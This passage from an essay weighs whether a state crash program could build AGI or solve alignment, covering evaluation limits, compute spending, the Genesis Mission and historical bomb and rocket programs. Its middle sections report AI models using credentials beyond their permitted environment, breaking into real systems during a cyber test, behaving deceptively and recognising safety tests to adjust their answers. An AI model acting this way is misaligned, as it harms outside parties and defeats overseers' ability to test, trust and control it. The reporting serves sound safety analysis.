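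That June, the company's co-founder Chris Olah drew this range as a scale of difficulty, with the steam engine near the easy end, Apollo in the middle, and P versus NP close to impossible. P versus NP is the question, posed in 1971, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Olah assigned probability to a wide range of difficulties and described safety research as a way to handle progressively harder cases.

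A crash program makes the most sense if alignment is near the middle of the difficulty range, because only a problem like Apollo, large but possible to plan, would clearly benefit from a deadline and a huge budget. If alignment resembles the steam engine, companies can probably manage it through ordinary improvement, and they have commercial reasons to try. If it resembles P versus NP, a sponsor cannot list the tasks to pay for. People also judge the companies differently depending on how hard they think alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks very good to people who think its current approach can solve the problem, while people who think the problem goes well beyond that approach see a grim outlook for everyone.

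Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so being at the hard end of the scale no longer puts a problem out of reach. But Lean could check that proof line by line, so mathematicians did not have to trust the system that wrote it. If an AI proposed a way to align its successors, no program could certify the proposal, and people would have to judge work they might not fully understand.

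### The case for ordinary iteration

Others think developers improve alignment much as they improve everything else, by finding a fault in one model, changing the training, and measuring the next model. The best evidence of this in 2026 comes from tests in which Anthropic deliberately left models room to misbehave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted environment in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This problem had already done harm outside the laboratory.

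The harm occurred during a security test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

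Claude models had also broken into real systems in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the search was intentionally broad and many of those transcripts may have given the model no chance to do anything similar.

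It was unclear whether the incidents counted as failures of alignment. Nathan Calvin, in criticisms listed by Mowshowitz, cites a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed "the misconfiguration" and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents published with earlier models, so it knew about them before they affected outsiders, but training had not yet removed them.

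Supporters of iteration can answer that the incidents exposed the faults, Anthropic worked on them, and the next measurements were much better. Engineers made aircraft safer in the same way. But the company's estimate of the overall risk rose during the year before Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month, although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so risk can rise even while misbehavior becomes rarer.

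### How companies and evaluators judge success now

Anthropic's own staff made the rating, and outside reviewers can agree with it without accepting their reasons. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. The company's safeguards and alignment training persuaded the reviewers less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

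METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker with every more capable model. A crash program for AGI would remove it on purpose.

Written thresholds do not settle such disagreements either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that used one assessment to examine misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

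All these judgments rely partly on tests that models increasingly recognize. In March, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) has described tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute states that alignment is not solved.

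The 96% means that evaluators had hardly any cases in which the model showed no suspicion to compare with the rest. The results may still be accurate, because a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, and such a model may give evaluators the answers they expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

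Car regulators have dealt with a cruder form of this problem. In 2015 US officials revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it.

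Tests can still catch a bad model and stop its release. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the results. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Better training may have fixed the faults, but a passing score alone can't show whether a model has stopped deceiving people or only deceives them less often during tests.

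### What a passing score leaves open

One explosion was enough to show that the plutonium bomb worked, and one landing was enough to show that Apollo had succeeded. An aligned model has to avoid serious failures across an enormous number of situations, many of which nobody has thought of, so no single success can show that a model is aligned.

Showing that a model rarely fails would take many tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of *N* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*N*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At that limit, a model that handles ten million tasks a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they aren't if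 the model can distinguish tests from real use.

Other industries do meet standards this demanding. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly that many hours before selling an airplane. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how those failures could combine, which they can do because they know what the parts are for and how they interact. So a safety goal can have an agreed test even when nobody can observe success directly, but the aircraft test depends on the kind of theory AI researchers lack.

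Evaluators also cannot safely test models in some of the most important situations. Yudkowsky worries about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Evaluators can pretend to give a model that power, but a capable model may recognize the pretense, and giving it real power would mean taking the risk they are trying to assess.

### Crash programs for safety

The closest thing to a crash program on alignment was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at a very large scale. OpenAI's definition of a solution included evidence and arguments that would convince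 the machine learning and safety community, a condition Kennedy didn't need to include in his goal for Apollo.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing resources and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share of compute. Because the team lasted only ten of its planned 48 months, it reveals little about whether such a program could succeed. Its history does suggest that a company may not protect a safety program's computing resources when its products need the same chips.

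The team's central idea looks more practical now that AI agents do a growing share of AI research. But alignment includes many of the tasks that METR found models still do poorly, such as judging philosophical arguments and designing evaluations. An automated researcher could run thousands of experiments, but someone would still have to decide whether the results showed a model was safe.

van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagines a larger effort. Scientists and officials realize that AGI is months or years away and probably catastrophic by default, so they gather dozens of the top AI researchers in a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not argue that this is likely or desirable. He uses the scenario to work out what researchers would need to have ready beforehand, and he lists two things: a shared understanding of the problem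 and a rough roadmap to a solution.

In his view, neither existed in 2022. Few leading AI scientists took the problem seriously enough to join, and he thought even very large sums would not make up for the lack of a common understanding. He also doubted that 40 excellent, well-funded researchers could finish in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. In Levin and Maas's terms, the problem had too little surface area. He recommended doing the preparatory work first, by making the case for the danger clearer and narrowing down the possible approaches.

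A reader of van Merwijk's post, sanxiyn, explained that the uranium bomb's planners had two main unknowns, the critical mass and the rate at which they could separate uranium-235. Dividing the first by the second gave the time required. If a bomb needed 50 kg and the plants produced 100 grams a day, it would be ready in 500 days. No pair of measurements would give such a date for alignment. Van Merwijk agreed that bomb theory in 1942 was far more advanced than the theory of aligned AGI.

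More people now take the danger seriously than in 2022, which meets part of his first condition. They still disagree about the goal. In 2018 Leike and colleagues defined a solution as a system that behaves as its user intends. By 2022 OpenAI's stated aim was a system that followed human intent and was also aligned with human values. A system that helps its user commit fraud meets the 2018 definition but not the later one. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asks the US government to fund a crash research project on threats from AI and other algorithms, but says that people cannot yet define what alignment would mean.

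Disagreement among experts would not by itself rule out an alignment program. Groves paid for rival enrichment methods while experts argued over which would work, but everyone could compare the methods by the amount and purity of the uranium they produced. Rival alignment teams have no common product to compare. A sponsor could respond by first paying for better measurement, much as the Human Genome Project began by improving sequencing methods. For example, researchers could test weaker models, publish predictions of how a stronger one will behave, and check those predictions after training it. Many teams could share this work, and it would show whether findings from one generation of models hold for the next. Tests would be much harder to design for a system that could recognize them despite its examiners' efforts to disguise them.

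## What a state crash program could add

Premise 4 is that a state can supply what private firms cannot. In 2020 the obvious example was money, since Levin and Maas assumed that only a few of the richest states could afford the $80 billion a year. Technology companies now spend far more than that on AI, so the case for a government program rests mainly on the government's legal powers, such as the power to take control of chips that rival companies own.

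### Spending as a share of GDP

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive years. Epoch AI puts NASA as a whole at about 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service reports that NASA's budget was $4.5 billion in 1966, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. That would put NASA's share closer to 0.6%.

For 2026, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The total of $740 billion is equivalent to 2.3% of the US GDP of about $31.8 trillion that the International Monetary Fund projected for the year, as cited in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. That is nearly six times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which was about 0.4%. In today's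 economy, 0.4% of GDP is about $127 billion, and each of the four companies plans to spend more than that by itself.

Some of this money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the data centers are abroad. But the four companies would still match the Manhattan Project's share if only a sixth of their spending went to AI in the United States. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) covers only business investment inside the country. Investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If AI explains the whole increase, AI spending is about 1.2% of GDP, three times Apollo's peak.

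| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.6–0.8% |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | 2.3% |
| US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |

Much of the equipment is imported, so the boom adds less to American output than these totals suggest (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026), though the companies still have to pay for the imports. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the US build-out to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share of the economy than the railroad or highway booms.

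AI companies can now spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo without state funding. Comparing total spending overstates their effort to build AGI, though, because the Manhattan Project spent its money on one goal, while the companies spend much of theirs on running existing models for customers and competing with one another.

A government could still matter as a lender if private money dried up. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of five big spenders on AI spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing reliance on leases, private credit and other outside financing. A state can keep borrowing when investors pull back. State lending would protect an AGI effort from a market crash, but it would not speed it up while investors are still willing to pay.

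### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how large a training run the United States could carry out if it pooled its AI computing in one project.

The first starts from a budget. Suppose the project spends NASA's peak share of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years, and a fifth of that goes on things other than hardware. In 2025 each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If that improves by 30% a year, the project ends up with:

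0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

Epoch assumes that chips do useful work at 40% of their peak speed and that less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. A 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) then comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second method starts from Nvidia's sales. American companies already had about $99 billion of AI hardware and, if existing trends continued, would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on more. By the end of 2027, their total stock would equal about 27 million H100s, enough to perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

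Epoch estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run up to then. If training compute kept quadrupling every year, companies would reach this scale without a national project about two years later.

The second method includes no government money and only pools chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Epoch estimates that pooling would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have, which is about a year of growth when compute quadruples annually. The other year seems to depend on giving one training run an unusually large share of the pool and finding enough electricity for it.

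Planned private spending has since overtaken the budget in the first method. Epoch's hypothetical program would cost $732 billion over three years, and the four companies plan to spend $740 billion in 2026 alone. A government that matched Epoch's budget today would add to this private spending, and would partly bid up the price of the chips the companies are also buying.

Epoch's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity looks too low. A fleet of 27 million H100s in 2025 servers would draw about 38 GW, including cooling. Epoch assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which roughly halves the total. It then seems to have multiplied the result by 40%, because the chips do useful work at only 40% of their peak speed. But a chip working below its peak speed still draws most of its full power. Without that step, the project needs about 18.5 GW, more than three times New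 York City's average demand.

The difference matters more for the electricity supply than for the budget. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, a 7.4 GW project would cost about $300 billion and an 18.5 GW project about $760 billion, which is roughly what the four companies plan to spend this year. Epoch's confidence about power rested partly on 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027. That would cover the smaller project but less than half of the larger one, which would probably have to spread the run over several sites or wait.

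### What only a government can do

Rival companies have little reason to give each other their chips, and antitrust law limits how closely they may cooperate. A government could bring the companies together in several ways, and what it gains depends partly on which it chooses.

The mildest design is a set of long-term contracts, as the congressional Commission proposed. The companies would stay separate and keep competing, but no single project would get the fourfold or fivefold gain in compute that Epoch describes. A joint venture like Aschenbrenner's would get that gain. A government laboratory with its own cluster would give officials the most control, but it would start far behind. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, has been vocal about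 a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing capacity. The Manhattan Project used a hybrid in which the Army owned the big plants and companies such as DuPont built and ran them.

Paying customers already use the chips in today's data centers, whereas nobody else was using the Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge. A project that pooled most of these chips for 100 days would shut down services that other businesses depend on and cut off the income that pays for the next generation of chips. The government would have to cover those losses or take only the chips that companies use for research and training.

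A government can also give a project priority over other users. This would probably help most with power, since many others compete for turbines and grid connections. Power plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, according to Epoch. A national project could use the Defense Production Act, which officials invoked more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, to claim turbines and other equipment first. It might also draw on nearby power stations. Epoch calculates that expanding a planned site in Texas or Pennsylvania to 7.4 GW would take only a few percent of either state's generating capacity.

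Priority orders would help less with chips, because they change who gets a factory's output first without increasing that output. Klein describes tight supplies of AI chips and memory, and if AI companies already buy most of what is available, a priority order would mainly move chips from one of them to another. Much of the production is also beyond the reach of American law. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate advanced memory.

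The third power is secrecy. A government can classify research, investigate staff before hiring them and imprison people who leak. These tools are much stronger than a company's, and they address Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. They can still fail, as they did when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

### What it cannot hurry

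Some steps must be done in order, whatever the budget. Before a very large run, developers train a series of smaller models to find faults that appear only with scale. Epoch suggests that this work is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. A national project would need nearly three tenfold increases in training compute. If developers needed six months after each increase to test and repair their methods, this work would take a year and a half, and the final run would add more than three months.

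Data is another limit. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 40 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens of text. To make up for missing text, the project would have to repeat data, generate more with AI or spend the compute on reinforcement learning, and researchers know less about how those methods behave at that scale.

A two-year lead would also bring a smaller gain than it sounds, at least as measured by loss. Two years amounts to a factor of 16 in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that is enough to train a model four times as large on four times as much text, which would remove about 40% of the loss that training can still remove. That could bring AGI forward if no new idea is needed. If one is, the extra compute would help only by letting researchers test more candidate ideas.

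A pooled cluster would suit such tests, and researchers could stop repeating experiments that rival companies have already done. But separate companies also pursue different approaches, as Groves's rival enrichment teams did. The head of a merged project would have to deliberately protect the less popular approaches, and the National Cancer Institute's heavy spending on the search for cancer viruses shows how easily a central planner can fail to do that.

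### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has to a crash program is the Genesis Mission, which Gil leads. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which created it, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the largest marshaling of the government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo program, as McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*.

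The mission is meant to apply AI to science, and the order does not mention AGI. It requires the Energy Department to combine federal datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

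The order also committed no money. By July 2026, however, federal agencies had pledged more than $5 billion, and the government had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). Those projects probably account for only a small part of the total. They came from an Energy Department call for applications, announced at $293 million, whereas the $5 billion comes from several agencies, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026).

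Universities lead 168 of the first Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. In October the department added $159 million for 12 second-phase projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). One will build a detailed simulation of the SPARC tokamak.

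The four technology companies plan to spend $5 billion about every two and a half days. Even if the agencies spent their whole pledge in one year, it would be about 0.016% of GDP, a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The mission also has a list of challenges, which officials review every year, and a promise about scientific productivity, which has no agreed measure, rather than a single goal like a bomb or a moon landing. In this respect it is more like the energy research of the 1970s than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Many small projects are a reasonable way to find out where AI is useful in science, but they are a poor test of whether a state can build AGI faster than companies.

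Its political support is also weaker than the Manhattan Project's. Gil wants Congress to appropriate more money for research and write the mission into law (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Critics find the mission's ambitions hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies. In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

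### Objections to a single national project

Tooze's point about AI's commercial origins is also a practical objection to a government taking charge. The Army created the nuclear industry and was its only customer, so it could direct the work without disrupting anyone's business. An AGI project would have to take over part of an industry that already has owners, customers and plans. Supporters can answer that governments have directed private industries before, as when American car makers switched from civilian cars to military equipment in 1942. But that was during a world war, and government orders replaced the lost sales.

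Critics also expect a secret project to lose the benefits of open research. Google's researchers published the transformer, and other companies built on it. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the Chinchilla formula only because Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart of their results. A closed project that had adopted the 2020 scaling advice might have taken longer to notice that the advice was wrong. One reply is that leading companies already keep most of their methods secret, so merging them could increase the exchange of ideas among the people who know the most. Los Alamos offers some support for this, because Oppenheimer insisted on regular meetings where scientists could discuss one another's problems, even though Groves wanted to keep them in separate compartments. Outsiders would still lose access to the research, including academics and independent evaluators who now find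 errors that insiders miss.

A race can also start from a mistake about the other side. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist who left Los Alamos because of it. The fear of Japan that led the government to fund DARPA's program in 1983 also proved exaggerated. Officials who think in terms of the nuclear comparison that Gibbons describes may be quick to assume that a rival is running its own Manhattan Project.

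Defenders of the wartime decision reply that nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1942, and that coming second would have been far worse than wasting $2 billion. That is a good reason to start before the evidence is complete, but a weaker one to continue after better evidence arrives. A government that accepts the argument should therefore decide beforehand what intelligence would make it slow down or stop.

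In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against an AGI Manhattan Project because rivals might sabotage it. A state that believed a competitor was about to gain lasting dominance would have strong reasons to hack the project or, if that failed, to attack its buildings. Satellites could easily spot a computing cluster of the necessary size. Pooling computing power at one site increases the danger, because one site is easier to disable than the scattered data centers of several companies.

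There are two main replies to the worry that a national project could provoke an attack. The first is that an attack on American soil would be extremely dangerous for the attacker, and a rival might doubt that AGI would be decisive enough to justify the risk. The second is that private companies could provoke the same fear if they came close to AGI by themselves, so avoiding a national project would not remove the threat. Avoiding one might still reduce the threat, since a government that announces a race to AGI tells its rivals what it intends to do with the data centers. Spreading the project over many sites would protect it better but slow it down somewhat.

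The last objection is that a single project concentrates power. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger in leaving command to a company's chief executive. Competing companies limit one another's power because customers and staff can leave for a rival, and outsiders can compare their models. A national project would remove that limit and put the most capable AI under whoever controls the executive branch. Its supporters would rely on Congress, the courts and the military chain of command to prevent abuse.

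The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for that kind of oversight. Congress funded it almost blindly, and Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he had to decide on its use. An AGI project could have stronger checks, such as outside evaluators with access to its models and a rule that no single official can change the system's instructions. Congress would need to impose them at the start, because secrecy would make missing checks harder to discover later.

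## What the analogy implies for states trying to catch up

If AGI is an engineering target, a state that starts late should be able to catch up by putting enough money, equipment and people into a known list of tasks. An authoritarian government might find this easier than a democracy, since it can order scientists and factories to take part. If AGI still depends on missing ideas, no government can produce them by order, and the advantage should go to the country whose researchers find and share ideas fastest. Past attempts to build bombs and moon rockets support both conclusions, but only under certain conditions.

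### Two programs that caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves had expected this to take up to 20 years. The country was already strong in nuclear physics, and two of its physicists had discovered spontaneous fission in 1940. Stalin approved a small program during the war under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but he made it a top priority only after Hiroshima, when he put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge.

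By then everyone knew that a bomb would work. That August the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account that described the main ways to make bomb fuel. Spies supplied much of what the report left out. Fuchs told Soviet intelligence that plutonium from reactors would need implosion, so Kurchatov's scientists never had to discover for themselves that a plutonium gun would fail. Their first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

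Even with a stolen design, the full-scale Soviet effort took about a year longer than the American one. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945, so engineers had to find more and build reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimates that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any espionage. In 1951 it tested a design of its own that was lighter than its copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful. American officials had made policy assuming that there was one atomic "secret" and that their monopoly would last. Wellerstein calls these beliefs deeply incorrect.

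China's program is known as "two bombs, one satellite", though the Chinese word for bomb also covers missiles. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. The Soviet Union had helped design China's uranium enrichment plant and had promised a sample bomb, but it broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960, and Chinese engineers finished the plant themselves. The government protected the program through a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in 1962 it set up a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could demand help from any ministry.

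The hydrogen bomb is the more interesting case because the method was still secret. China got from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the United States had taken more than seven years. A group led by Yu Min, a physicist who had never studied abroad, found a workable design in 1965. Writers still argue over whether foreign leaks helped, but Yu's group certainly knew that a solution existed, which nobody had known in 1950.

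### Two programs that failed

Germany started its uranium project in 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project, with Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn among its scientists. It never produced a bomb or even a working reactor. In 1942 the German army decided that the research could not yield a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of it. In total, Germany spent roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

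The German project also wrongly ruled out graphite for its reactors. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it was unsuitable, but his sample was impure. In the United States, Szilard suspected that traces of boron were spoiling such measurements and pressed suppliers for cleaner graphite, which Fermi used in Chicago. Wilhelm Hanle identified the boron in Germany, but officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. They relied instead on heavy water from Norway until saboteurs and bombers cut off the supply. The Nazi government had also driven out many physicists who might have helped, including Bethe and Peierls.

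In August 1945, British intelligence was holding Heisenberg and nine colleagues captive and secretly recording their conversations. Heisenberg at first did not believe the news about Hiroshima. About a week later, he gave the others a largely correct explanation of how the bomb worked. Knowing that someone had succeeded made him reconsider a problem he had got wrong for years.

The N1, the Soviet moon rocket, failed even though its designers knew the same rocket equation as NASA. The Soviet government approved a moon landing in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and spent much less on it than the United States did. The N1's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading maker of large rocket engines, over which fuel to use. Korolev turned to a company that had mostly made aircraft engines, and the N1's first stage ended up with 30 small rocket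 engines.

If each engine had a 99% chance of working, all 30 on the N1's first stage would work on 74% of flights, compared with 95% for the Saturn V's five. The N1 could lose a few engines and keep flying, but only if its control system shut down the right ones. Testing could have exposed such problems, as it did with the Saturn V's F-1 engine. But the program had no stand big enough to fire the whole first stage, and it could not test the engines before flight because some of their valves worked only once. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was burning.

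### What made the difference

| Program | Proof that the goal was possible | Outside help | Resources | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Yes, from 1945 | Detailed stolen designs | Nearly unlimited | One command |
| Chinese bombs and satellite | Yes | Soviet help until 1960 | Very large for a poor country | One commission over all ministries |
| German uranium project | No | Little | About a thousandth of the US total | Rival institutes |
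| N1 moon rocket | Only from July 1969 | Little | Well below Apollo's | Feuding design bureaus |

Dictatorships ran all four programs, so the type of government cannot explain why two succeeded. Democracies also caught up. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France did in 1960. The power to command helped Beria and Zhou, but the Soviet government had the same power over its rocket designers and let them feud.

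Four cases are too few to separate the causes, because the successful programs combined money, unified command and proof that the goal was achievable. Stolen technical detail looks like the least necessary of the four causes, because Holloway estimates that it saved the Soviet Union two or three years, and China built its hydrogen bomb without any known equivalent. Knowing the physics was not enough to make the N1, the Soviet moon rocket, succeed.

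The cases also suggest that when ideas are missing, the most inventive country may have only a temporary advantage. Once its product is public, competitors know that the missing idea exists and can search for it with much more confidence, so the lead may last only as long as their search. Inventiveness still matters, since Germany lost ground by expelling scientists and leaving a bad measurement uncorrected.

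### Is China racing to AGI?

In 2024, when the congressional Commission called for an American race to AGI, there was little evidence that the Chinese state was in one. Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the Commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only in connection with its own recommendation and described no Chinese program to build it. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, an ambitious industrial goal that a country can pursue without trying to build AGI.

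The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats frontier AI research and wide adoption of AI as parts of one strategy. It cites a state-backed institute for general AI founded in Beijing in 2020, a 2023 city plan to explore new paths to general AI, and an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to seize the lead in AI.

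Much of this case depends on translation. The Chinese term can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and it does not necessarily imply what "AGI" does in English, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). One event the Jamestown Foundation cites is a contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of the technology, which drew more than 120 companies. The contest seems more like an effort to promote general-purpose software than an attempt to build AGI in the English sense.

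The strongest official evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In March 2026 China's new Five-Year Plan promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and takes the wording to suggest that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling is the only route. AI Safety in China similarly sees no near-term timeline in the wording, and notes that the plan is mostly about using AI productively. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post, complains that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

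Other observers describe the same priorities. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone remarkably subdued for a country that then had seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both state policy and the constraints on their industry.

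China's leaders call their method for large national projects the new whole-nation system, an updated form of the mobilization that produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state's role in AI is to build computing centers, fund research and set standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. The state's role is large, but this is not a crash program for AGI, which would need a deadline and central direction.

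A secret program could still exist. China hid its most ambitious chipmaking project for years, so a lack of public evidence proves little. But a secret program would need a training cluster that satellites would probably reveal, and researchers have looked for one.

### Computing power

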